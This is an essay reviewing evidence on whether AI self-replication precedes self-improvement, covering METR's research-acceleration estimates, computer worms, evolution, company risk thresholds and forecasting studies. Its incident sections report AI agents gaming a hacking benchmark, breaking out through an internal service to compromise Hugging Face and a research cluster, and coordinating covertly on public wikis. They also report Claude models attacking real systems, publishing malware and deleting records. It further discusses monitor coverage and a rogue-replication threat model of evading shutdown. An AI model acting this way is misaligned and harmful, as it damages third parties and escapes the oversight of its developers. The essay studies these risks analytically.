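METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. But nobody ran a controlled experiment comparing similar teams with and without AI. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, and METR says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a large speed-up,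 which is one reason to take the result seriously.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the acceleration. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, finds that the best scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, without accelerating. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone can be read this way, apart from one jump in 2026. But he argues that the acceleration becomes clear when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

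The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The article uses the term to mean AI helping scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is much weaker than a system improving itself without people. The article also mentions a faster release schedule, but this is weak evidence that progress has sped up, because a company can also release models more often by making each one a smaller step. The article therefore gives little reason to extend METR's factor of two beyond the one company it was found at.

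OpenAI's November report also has evidence on where the ideas for better models come from. According to The Rundown AI, staff OpenAI interviewed credited a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Improvement inside the data centre

All of this happened without an earlier stage of self-replication. OpenAI's researchers often run four or more agents at once, and some agents start further agents to help them, but all of these agents use machines and services that the company provides. An agent can contribute to the next model without finding a computer, moving its weights there or keeping a copy running in secret.

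A defender of the three-stage argument could argue that self-replication did come before self-improvement. The first Fudan systems copied themselves in December 2024, before the Darwin Gödel Machine existed and before AI did much of any company's research. That order holds only if AlphaZero, which came seven years earlier, doesn't count as self-improvement. Even if it holds, the researchers who built the systems that came after Fudan's didn't use self-replication, so the dates don't show that one led to the other.

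The first stage of the argument, general intelligence, has better support. The amount of code Anthropic produced per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. This is consistent with the idea that broad, adaptable ability makes an AI useful for AI research. Narrower kinds of self-improvement don't require that ability, as AlphaZero shows.

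People still direct the process. At OpenAI, they set priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or stop a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the company's agents write. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

People can direct AI agents without watching every step, but at large scale their control depends on other AI systems to pick out what they should look at. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. Automatic monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of them before the agent could act. Other monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of these.

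People can still interrupt the work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on models of that class fell by 59 per cent, but researchers used the freed chips for other models, which made up about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI could slow work on one model much more easily than it could slow research as a whole. The July episode also shows that an AI can break through its developer's security while still inside the data centre, long before it can build its own successor.

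### Whether better parts add up to a self-sustaining process

Klainerman accepts that AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improve parts of their own problem-solving machinery, but he denies that this comes close to the self-sustaining acceleration that Vinge predicted. He compares this work with the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, researchers can make many of a cell's components but cannot get them to sustain one another. Reactions that work separately may fail when combined. For example, in one experiment on making lipids, molecules found in cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield.

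Autonomy is the key point of this comparison. A living thing reproduces and evolves without scientists redesigning it, and takes what it needs from its surroundings. By the same standard, a self-improving AI would need computing power, electricity and data but no people. Klainerman regards improving particular components under human direction as a radically different achievement.

Klainerman's second argument is about new ideas. Present AI systems improve on measures that people give them, such as prediction error or the speed of a program, and he asks what measure could have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, any major improvement in AI that needs a new idea or a fundamental change of design will still come from people.

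The trend data suggest that the components do work together at at least one company. METR's estimate concerns the finished models, so it reflects the whole research process. If faster coding had only created delays elsewhere, the models would not have improved faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

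Anthropic responds that AI research rarely needs new ideas. Advances such as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this work. Even if Claude never learned to choose good research directions, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to AI.

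These replies are effective against the claim that better components need not make the whole process faster, but they don't refute the claim about autonomy, because people were part of the process throughout. Research could speed up enormously and still stop if people left, even if they did only a twentieth of the original work. Anthropic has already met a mild form of this problem, with human review becoming a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

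Klainerman's comparison also has a weakness. Chemists are trying to assemble a living system from parts that have never worked together in a laboratory, while AI companies start with a working research process and replace the human steps one at a time. They can check after each change that the process still works. But the remaining steps may be the hardest to replace, and METR's failed attempt to get useful test designs from AI suggests that some of them are.

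He also describes creating self-replicating life as a more modest goal than building an AI that endlessly improves itself. Self-replication might therefore come first, but self-improvement would not have to depend on it, and none of the steps that AI companies are now automating requires an AI to copy itself. The most direct test of Klainerman's claim is how much AI research AI does with no human involvement. In August 2026, Anthropic found no kind of research task in its survey that AI did entirely on its own.

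## The historical record: worms, evolution and AI incidents

Laboratory tests and company records on AI cover only a few years, but programs have been copying themselves across real networks since the 1980s, and living things for billions of years. In both longer records, replication came before general intelligence. The AI incidents of 2026 test the argument differently because they involved adaptable systems that did real harm. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in most detail, neither company reported that a model had copied itself.

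### Two computer worms

Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and spread "a fully working version of itself" to other machines. This is what "self-replication" means in the three-stage argument.

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which at the time connected about 60,000 computers. On each machine it reached, the worm searched files for other machines to attack. It broke into them through flaws in two common programs, or by guessing a user's password and logging in elsewhere as that user. Its guesses included the user's account name, that name backwards and a built-in list of 432 words. It then sent over a 99-line program, which the new machine compiled and ran to fetch the rest of the worm.

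The worm was running at Cornell by about 5 p.m. and had reached Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT before midnight. Nobody knows exactly how many machines it infected. GAO (1989), the auditing office of the US Congress, traced the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10 per cent of MIT's machines, which somebody then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network put the number between 1,000 and 3,000, and the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The lower loss figure must be too low, because two government laboratories alone reported a combined $172,500. The worm destroyed no files, and most of the cost was staff time and lost computing time.

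The worm had several ways to break into a machine but no means of finding new ones. Just over a day after it appeared, staff at Purdue University confirmed that they could block it by creating a folder called "sh" in the place where it assembled itself. The worm normally gave its program that name. Morris had provided a second name in case a file called "sh" already existed, but he had not planned for a folder. An agent that could read an error message and try something else, as some of the Fudan systems did, would probably have got past this.

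The worm did not improve either. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, points out that each copy relied on what it found on its own machine and received no information from other copies. The worm was supposed to check for other copies and limit how many ran on one machine, but one copy in seven skipped the check by design, and the check often failed. Copies accumulated and slowed the machines so much that people noticed the worm. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, considered this flaw critical to the worm's failure. They worried about a better version, but expected a person to write it. Their team at MIT thought the decoded program should stay private, in case somebody modified it and released a more damaging strain.

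The Slammer worm of 25 January 2003 was much simpler and faster. It was 376 bytes long, about the length of three or four English sentences, and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched about six months earlier. Because the whole worm fitted into a single packet of data, an infected machine could send it to one random address after another without waiting for replies. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all. Code Red, a 2001 worm, infected more machines but took 37 minutes to double in number.

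Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone overloaded networks. Airlines cancelled flights, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did the data-entry terminals of the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began blocking the worm within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

The worm's author also made two mistakes in the code that picked random addresses, so any one copy could reach only part of the internet. Every copy had the same mistakes and could not correct them.

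These worms are better evidence than von Neumann's automaton or a program that prints its own text, because they spread on real networks while people were trying to stop them. They got onto new machines by breaking in, which is the third of the four degrees of copying. Lasting for months is harder. The Morris worm was gone from most sites within two days, but Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, was still on hundreds of thousands of computers ten years later, despite an organised effort to remove it. So for software in general, self-replication does not require general intelligence, even in hostile conditions.

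A defender of the three-stage argument can correctly reply that an AI model is far larger than Slammer, which was 376 bytes. The smallest model that copied itself in the Fudan tests had about 14 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its file would be 28 gigabytes and take about 37 minutes to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second. Over the same connection, an infected machine could in principle send more than 30,000 copies of Slammer every second. A large model would also need a machine powerful enough to run it. The worms are a poor guide to how fast an AI could spread, and they don't show whether a system of that size would need general intelligence to keep finding suitable machines.

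These worms are more relevant to the claim that serious danger begins only with self-improvement, because they could have done more harm without being able to think or improve themselves. Moore and colleagues thought that Slammer would probably have had far more severe effects with a malicious payload. Experts GAO consulted said that a slightly enhanced Morris worm could have erased files or secretly altered them for weeks.

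### The order in evolution

The oldest widely accepted fossils are about 3.5 billion years old and come from microbes, which could already reproduce. Adaptation by natural selection followed, and general intelligence came late. If those 3.5 billion years were a single day, our own species would appear in the last eight seconds. Even if we generously counted every mammal as generally intelligent, general intelligence would appear after 10:30 p.m. Biologists disagree about whether the first replicating molecules came before or after self-sustaining chemical reactions, but on either view intelligence played no part.

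This order differs from the three-stage one in putting general intelligence last instead of first. Replication still comes before improvement. In evolution, natural selection among slightly different copies leads from replication to improvement, and someone defending premise 3 could fairly cite this. But no organism sets out to improve itself or its offspring, and selection improves only what helps copies survive and multiply, which need not be general ability.

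In 1967, the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues published an experiment that shows how far the two can diverge. They used the genetic material of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. This material is a strand of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. The researchers put it in a test tube with the building blocks of RNA and the enzyme that copies it. After a few minutes they moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They made 74 such transfers, allowing less time for copying as they went. Strands that were copied faster made up more of each sample.

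By the end, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length, and the enzyme could copy it much faster. In nature, the virus needs the missing parts, which include instructions for its shell and for part of the copying enzyme. In the test tube, the researchers supplied the enzyme and the RNA didn't need a shell, so those instructions only slowed copying. Selection for fast copying had produced RNA that could no longer infect bacteria.

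Something similar happened in Tierra, a simulation that the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. Tierra was a virtual computer in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. The simulation occasionally changed programs at random, and it deleted old or faulty ones when memory filled up. Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying code and reproduced by running a neighbour's, which made them parasites. Next came programs that resisted the parasites, and then programs that took over a parasite's processing time to copy themselves.

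The programs became better at copying themselves, exploiting one another and avoiding exploitation, although Ray had designed none of this. One descendant could copy itself unaided with 22 instructions, little more than a quarter of the original length. In the digital primordial soup, by contrast, the set-up favoured programs that solved algebra problems, and that ability evolved. Replication produces variants, and the environment determines whether the ones that survive are more capable. If copies of an AI competed only at spreading, smaller models might well win, because they move faster and fit on more machines.

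Evolution is an imperfect analogy for AI. It can preserve an improvement only if the organism that carries it reproduces, so in biology replication has to come first. Engineers can save a better design in a file and revise it later without any machine copying itself. They can also aim for intelligence directly, which evolution can't do. And exact copies of an AI's weights would lack the variation that natural selection requires. Evolution is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence must always come before replication, but we can't use it to predict the order in which engineered systems will gain these capabilities. The same differences weaken any argument from evolution for premise 3.

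### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

The AI incidents involved systems much closer to the ones the three-stage argument is about. The best documented incident began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no internet access but could reach an internal service that stored software packages. In training runs since May, agents had been leaving each other messages on this service and had found a way to make it send requests to the internet for them.

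OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what the agents did with this access. On 10 July, one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

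The agents were trying to cheat. Of the exercises discussed on the message board, 198, or 93 per cent, were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already found the right flag by cheating, but they carried on because the published version of the test also checks how a solver got the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the rest of the break-in did not raise their scores.

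Other OpenAI agents, which did have permission to use the web, turned a German-language coding site called DseWiki into a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents*. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent directed the others to a backup page (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, a second Fortune article (2026) reported that researchers had traced agents to 12 more websites.

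### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. It described three incidents on 30 July and later added a fourth. In all four, Claude was instructed that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a mistake in the set-up, it was connected to the internet, so it could reach those systems without breaking out of the test environment.

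| Model | What it did | How it treated the evidence that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software and got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
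| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts | Eventually recognised that they were real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In the most elaborate attempt, Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter the database.

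That is adaptivity, which the Morris worm lacked when it encountered a folder called "sh". It supports the first stage of the argument in that the ability to change approach when a plan fails made the harm possible.

In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to think the targets were simulated. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with edits that made it clearer the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic later concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that its conduct had been reckless.

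### Whether any model copied or improved itself

In July, Anthropic addressed whether Claude had copied itself in the first three incidents, writing in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that "in none of these situations did Claude exfiltrate itself". Anthropic later wrote that all four incidents involved single instances of Claude with no goals beyond the assigned task, which makes self-copying in the fourth unlikely but does not explicitly rule it out.

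OpenAI does not say whether any agent copied a model's weights or trained a successor. Agents left programs running on Hugging Face's servers, and Claude's package ended up on 15 machines. These were ordinary software that a model had written or controlled, so finding them on a new machine doesn't mean the model had moved there.

Something a little like self-improvement happened at OpenAI. Agents' discoveries stayed on the message board, and later agents used them to get further, much as notes helped the small models in Anthropic's household-device study. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some elaborate cheating, which may have made the model more inclined to use similar methods in the July tests. That training did change the model's weights, but OpenAI ran it, and OpenAI does not describe any agent as trying to make a better model.

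The incidents therefore count against the view that danger begins only at the third stage. They were losses of control under the weaker definition, that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, but not under the stricter definition of Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI and Anthropic could still stop their models without extreme cost. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" and said that present capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

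### The incidents nobody has reported

Disclosed incidents are not a random sample. Engadget, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had known about the activity on DseWiki for weeks before outside researchers made it public. The company replied that there was no clear standard for reporting such cases. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, told Reuters in July that he believed other companies had kept similar incidents quiet.

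Companies can also miss incidents in their own records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed the ones containing the fourth case. Its second search covered about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the search found nothing else of similar severity. METR's database, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on public reports, and METR warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or undetected.

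Despite this selection, one well-documented case is enough to show that an AI can cause harm without copying or improving itself. The lack of any known case of self-replication is weaker evidence, because an incident in which a model copied itself and hid would be among the hardest to find.

The incidents are also a poor guide to how often models behave this way in ordinary use, because these models were taking hacking tests without the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later gave its model the instructions and software that customers get with ChatGPT, its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

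The harm was also limited. The models exposed private data, deleted some records and created a great deal of work for people, but the companies could shut them down because they were running on computers the companies controlled. A catastrophe would require far greater damage, or a system that people could not switch off, and small breaches do not establish that a model could get that far without copying itself. A defender of the three-stage argument can reasonably say that self-replication would have made the July breach much worse, since OpenAI could not have stopped copies running on machines it didn't know about. The agents had administrator access to a research cluster and code running on another company's servers, which would have helped them copy themselves, but nothing OpenAI has published indicates that they tried.

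## Expert judgement: risk thresholds and forecasting studies

Experts have had to write rules about self-replication and self-improvement without knowing which would come first. Some signed public statements about what AI systems must never do. AI companies set capability thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. One research institute asked forecasters for probabilities. Nearly all of these efforts treated the two capabilities as separate dangers rather than consecutive stages.

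### Statements that join the two with "or"

In January 2017, AI researchers, economists, legal scholars and philosophers met at Asilomar in California and produced 23 principles for developing AI. The California legislature later endorsed them. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces the full text. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to "recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity".

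In the principle, "quality" refers to self-improvement and "quantity" to self-replication, and the "or" means that either is enough to require strict controls. A system that multiplied without improving would need them, and so would one that improved itself on a single computer, even if neither were generally intelligent. The principle covers only systems *designed* to do these things, so it omits the machine in the three-stage argument, which starts to copy itself although nobody built it to do so.

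The organisers kept only those principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. This rule favours wording that people with different theories can accept, so someone who expected replication first could sign principle 22 as easily as someone who expected the opposite. By the time of the California resolution, about 1,800 AI and robotics researchers and 3,900 other people had signed. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that the meeting was invitation-only and that many of the principles are vague and avoid the question of what counts as a risk, and for whom. The signatures show that a worry was widespread among people already interested in the subject, but they are not evidence about how the danger would unfold.

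Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, and that models have to pass tests before release. His example was a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", a phrase that DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* also reported. (To self-exfiltrate is to copy one's own weights out of the developer's computers.) He offered to send the senators a long list of other tests. His plan faintly resembles the first two stages, because general capability would decide who needed a licence and replication would be one of the things tested afterwards. But he was describing a procedure for regulators, and he did not mention self-improvement in that answer.

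The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the statement closest to the three-stage argument. It came from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together leading scientists from China and the West. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks. The statement's first red line, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and help.

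The scientists again used "or", but this rule is about what a system is *able* to do, so it covers abilities that nobody planned. It also covers creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so an AI crosses the line if it builds a different system as capable as itself, even though that system is neither an exact copy nor an improvement. The signatories expected the risks of misuse and loss of control to grow greatly as AI approaches or passes human intelligence, which is roughly the first stage, but they did not tie the red line to any level of intelligence.

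The title of the first Fudan study also refers to a red line, but it is debatable whether the systems it tested crossed the Beijing red line. They copied themselves, but on the researchers' instructions and equipment, which closely resembles human approval and assistance. However, the Beijing red line concerns ability, and a system that can copy itself when instructed might also be able to do so without instruction.

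Later statements changed the emphasis. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave three examples of red lines: unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems, and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the scientists at the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London, ranked cyberattacks as the most urgent danger, with biological misuse close behind. Neither requires an AI to copy or improve itself. The scientists also regarded events in cybersecurity as a warning about broader challenges, including loss of control.

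### How companies moved their thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. A model met this threshold if it succeeded at half of a set of test tasks.

In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this trigger to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would run more tests and speed up its preparations, but stricter safeguards would no longer follow automatically. The new policy also added a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's reason was that AI development might otherwise outpace its ability to deal with new risks. In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels, with the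 dramatic speed-up as the higher one.

OpenAI made a similar change. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, had a category called "model autonomy" that included both replication and self-improvement. The April 2025 version separated them. Self-improvement became one of three "tracked" categories, along with cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and it has two levels:

- **High:** the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
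- **Critical:** AI research is fully automated. One sign would be that OpenAI achieves a whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI made autonomous replication and adaptation a "research" category, which it studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The research categories don't yet meet all of these criteria, but OpenAI may start tracking them later.

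Both companies shifted their attention from replication to self-improvement, the same order as in the three-stage argument. Anthropic did so because it was worried about the pace of development, and OpenAI because it was sorting risks by how well it could define and measure them, not because models had started replicating. Neither company's thresholds make replication a condition for self-improvement. A model could reach OpenAI's critical level entirely on OpenAI's own computers, with OpenAI starting every copy.

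Google DeepMind's 2025 policy instead describes the danger as people misusing models that can accelerate AI progress, which could put other powerful models in unsafe hands. This could happen without the AI getting out of control.

By 2026, the research thresholds were the ones that mattered in practice. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In June, Anthropic had begun limiting how well Claude helps outsiders with work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. The company cited recent models' ability to accelerate their own development (quoted in Willison, 2026). This safeguard addresses other people's use of AI to improve AI and does not concern self-replication.

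Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that the leading AI companies have largely defined the thresholds in these rules themselves. When a company moves a threshold, outsiders often can't tell whether it learned something or found the old one inconvenient. Outside assessment only partly solves this problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's partly redacted study of the company's research speed, which came out shortly before a stock market launch at which Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

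Salib raises a different problem, which is that focusing on unimportant paths to danger could lead people to overlook the important ones. This applies to any list of thresholds. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example, since OpenAI has not reported that the agents involved had replicated or built a successor. But OpenAI's framework also tracks hacking ability, so a policy with several independent categories has some protection against a mistaken theory of how AI becomes dangerous.

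### Where to draw the line for self-improvement

A threshold for self-improvement is hard to set because ordinary AI development already uses AI. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit organisation, started a project on this problem with an $875,000 grant. In *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), IST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on any signals that self-improvement calls for closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

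IST expects recursive self-improvement to come from gains that compound across models, their tools and the software that coordinates agents, rather than from a single breakthrough. In the same announcement, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, IST's partner, predicts that self-improvement will "compress years of AI development into days". Both could be right if the process starts gradually and runs fast later, but they suggest different rules. A gradual start would give regulators time to notice a series of small steps, whereas detecting a sudden jump would require a warning system set up beforehand.

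Krystal Jackson, who leads the project, asks in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* what separates true recursive self-improvement from everyday AI development, and which "configurations" need stricter protection. The word "configurations" is useful because the same model might be harmless as a coding assistant but worrying as part of a system that designs, trains and approves its own successor. A test of the model alone could miss the difference.

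A more detailed scheme appeared in China in July 2026. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their rules on a model's capabilities and on catastrophic risk, without breaking down the loop by which AI improves AI. The article proposes five levels:

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
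| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation, with logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure | Limited resources, compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Special licence, continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself fully and recursively | No unsupervised development; international assessment of every experiment |

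AlphaEvolve, which improves programs against a score that people define, would fit level 2. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own software, is closer to level 3. By Anthropic's figure, Claude leads 26 per cent of research work, which would put the company somewhat short of level 4.

No stage of the scheme requires the AI to escape or copy itself. The scheme does include a "resource gate", which controls access to important resources, and a rule that one system must not handle every part of the loop. These would also make escape harder, but their purpose is to keep people involved in the process. Scribner (2026) takes a compatible view in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, writing that crossing the self-improvement threshold is not dangerous by itself and that the fear is of rogue agents combined with a lack of human control.

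### The case for treating replication as a key threshold

In 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who also co-wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and Épiphanie Gédéon argued that the field was giving up on replication too early. Their LessWrong post, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, described the ability to survive and spread as a possible point of no return. Developers can withdraw a dangerous model from their own servers, but they could not recall one that was running on computers all over the world and paying for them itself.

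*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, examines how far such a population could get. It follows a model that has left its developer's control, perhaps through theft or an open release, as it earns money, buys chips and avoids a shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents growing into a population that could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. If they took 5 per cent of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy gaming graphics cards, which are easier to get than data-centre chips, and spread them over many small hidden sites.

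This is a serious argument for watching replication, and it partly supports the three-stage account, because METR assumed agents that were already very capable. But it doesn't support the step from replication to self-improvement. The danger METR describes comes from the number of agents and the money they control, and would exist even if none of them became more intelligent.

The main reason to doubt that replication is the key threshold is that by the time a model can survive on its own, its developer will probably have a stronger one running on far better hardware. If that stronger model can be trusted, people can use it to help find and stop the rogue copies. If it can't, the stronger model inside the data centre is the more urgent problem. This argument depends on how quickly models reach the public. Open-weight models are only months behind, so the developer's advantage might be small,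 and a network of hidden sites running rogue copies could outlast it.

Segerie's later textbook chapter doesn't present the two capabilities as a sequence either. Grey and Segerie list autonomous replication among dangerous capabilities, next to deception and power-seeking, and discuss self-improvement separately, under the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

### A forecasting study that asked about both

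The best numbers come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were "concerned", all of them experts suggested by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, or by others in the effective altruism community. The other 11 were "skeptics": two experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions.

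Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked for 31. They read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls. They also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The two groups barely converged. The skeptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

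The question about replication reduced expected disagreement more than any other question for 2030. It was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could devise strategies for replicating by themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Two other questions were closely related to self-improvement. One, "AI writes AI", was about an AI creating and deploying new AI software autonomously. The other was whether the computing power needed for a leading result in a major field of AI would fall by 99% within one month. Both groups thought such a fall was unlikely unless AI had found extraordinary ways to make itself more efficient.

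| Question | Chance of "yes" (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk estimate if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication, resources and evading shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI writes AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% |
| Hundredfold efficiency gain in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% |

All figures are group medians. The two groups disagreed about which capability would be the worse sign. Proof of replication would multiply the skeptics' median estimate by ten, while AI writing AI would only double it. The concerned group found the two self-improvement questions more alarming, and a "yes" on replication would leave its median unchanged at 25 per cent.

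Replication was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant, counting two versions of the question. "AI writes AI" came next, with 7. Even the best crux would resolve little of the disagreement. One typical pair's estimates were about 23 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen that gap to about 30 points, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted "yes" at 22 per cent, based on the pair's own forecasts, so the expected gap was about 21.5 points, roughly 5 per cent smaller than before. Most of the expected agreement comes from replication not appearing, which would reassure the concerned side.

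The participants' reasons are more informative about the three stages than the medians are. One skeptic, called James in the study, doubted that the replication question described a path to disaster. He thought the abilities might be barely present, the AI might never use them outside a test, and people would probably respond with better safeguards. He also pointed out that the question did not require the AI to be capable of self-improvement. This objection is close to the view that serious danger begins only at the third stage. Imagining a "yes" made some concerned participants more worried, because it would mean that AI was advancing quickly, and others less worried, because it would mean that testers had caught the ability in time.

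### What the probabilities leave open

It is tempting to read an order into the table. The concerned group gave replication a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and AI writing AI only 10 per cent, so perhaps they expected replication first. But the same two numbers fit very different beliefs:

| Belief | Both happen | Only replication | Only AI writes AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI cannot write AI unless it can replicate | 10% | 15% | 0% | 75% |
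| The two are independent | 2.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 67.5% |
| At most one of them happens | 0% | 25% | 10% | 65% |

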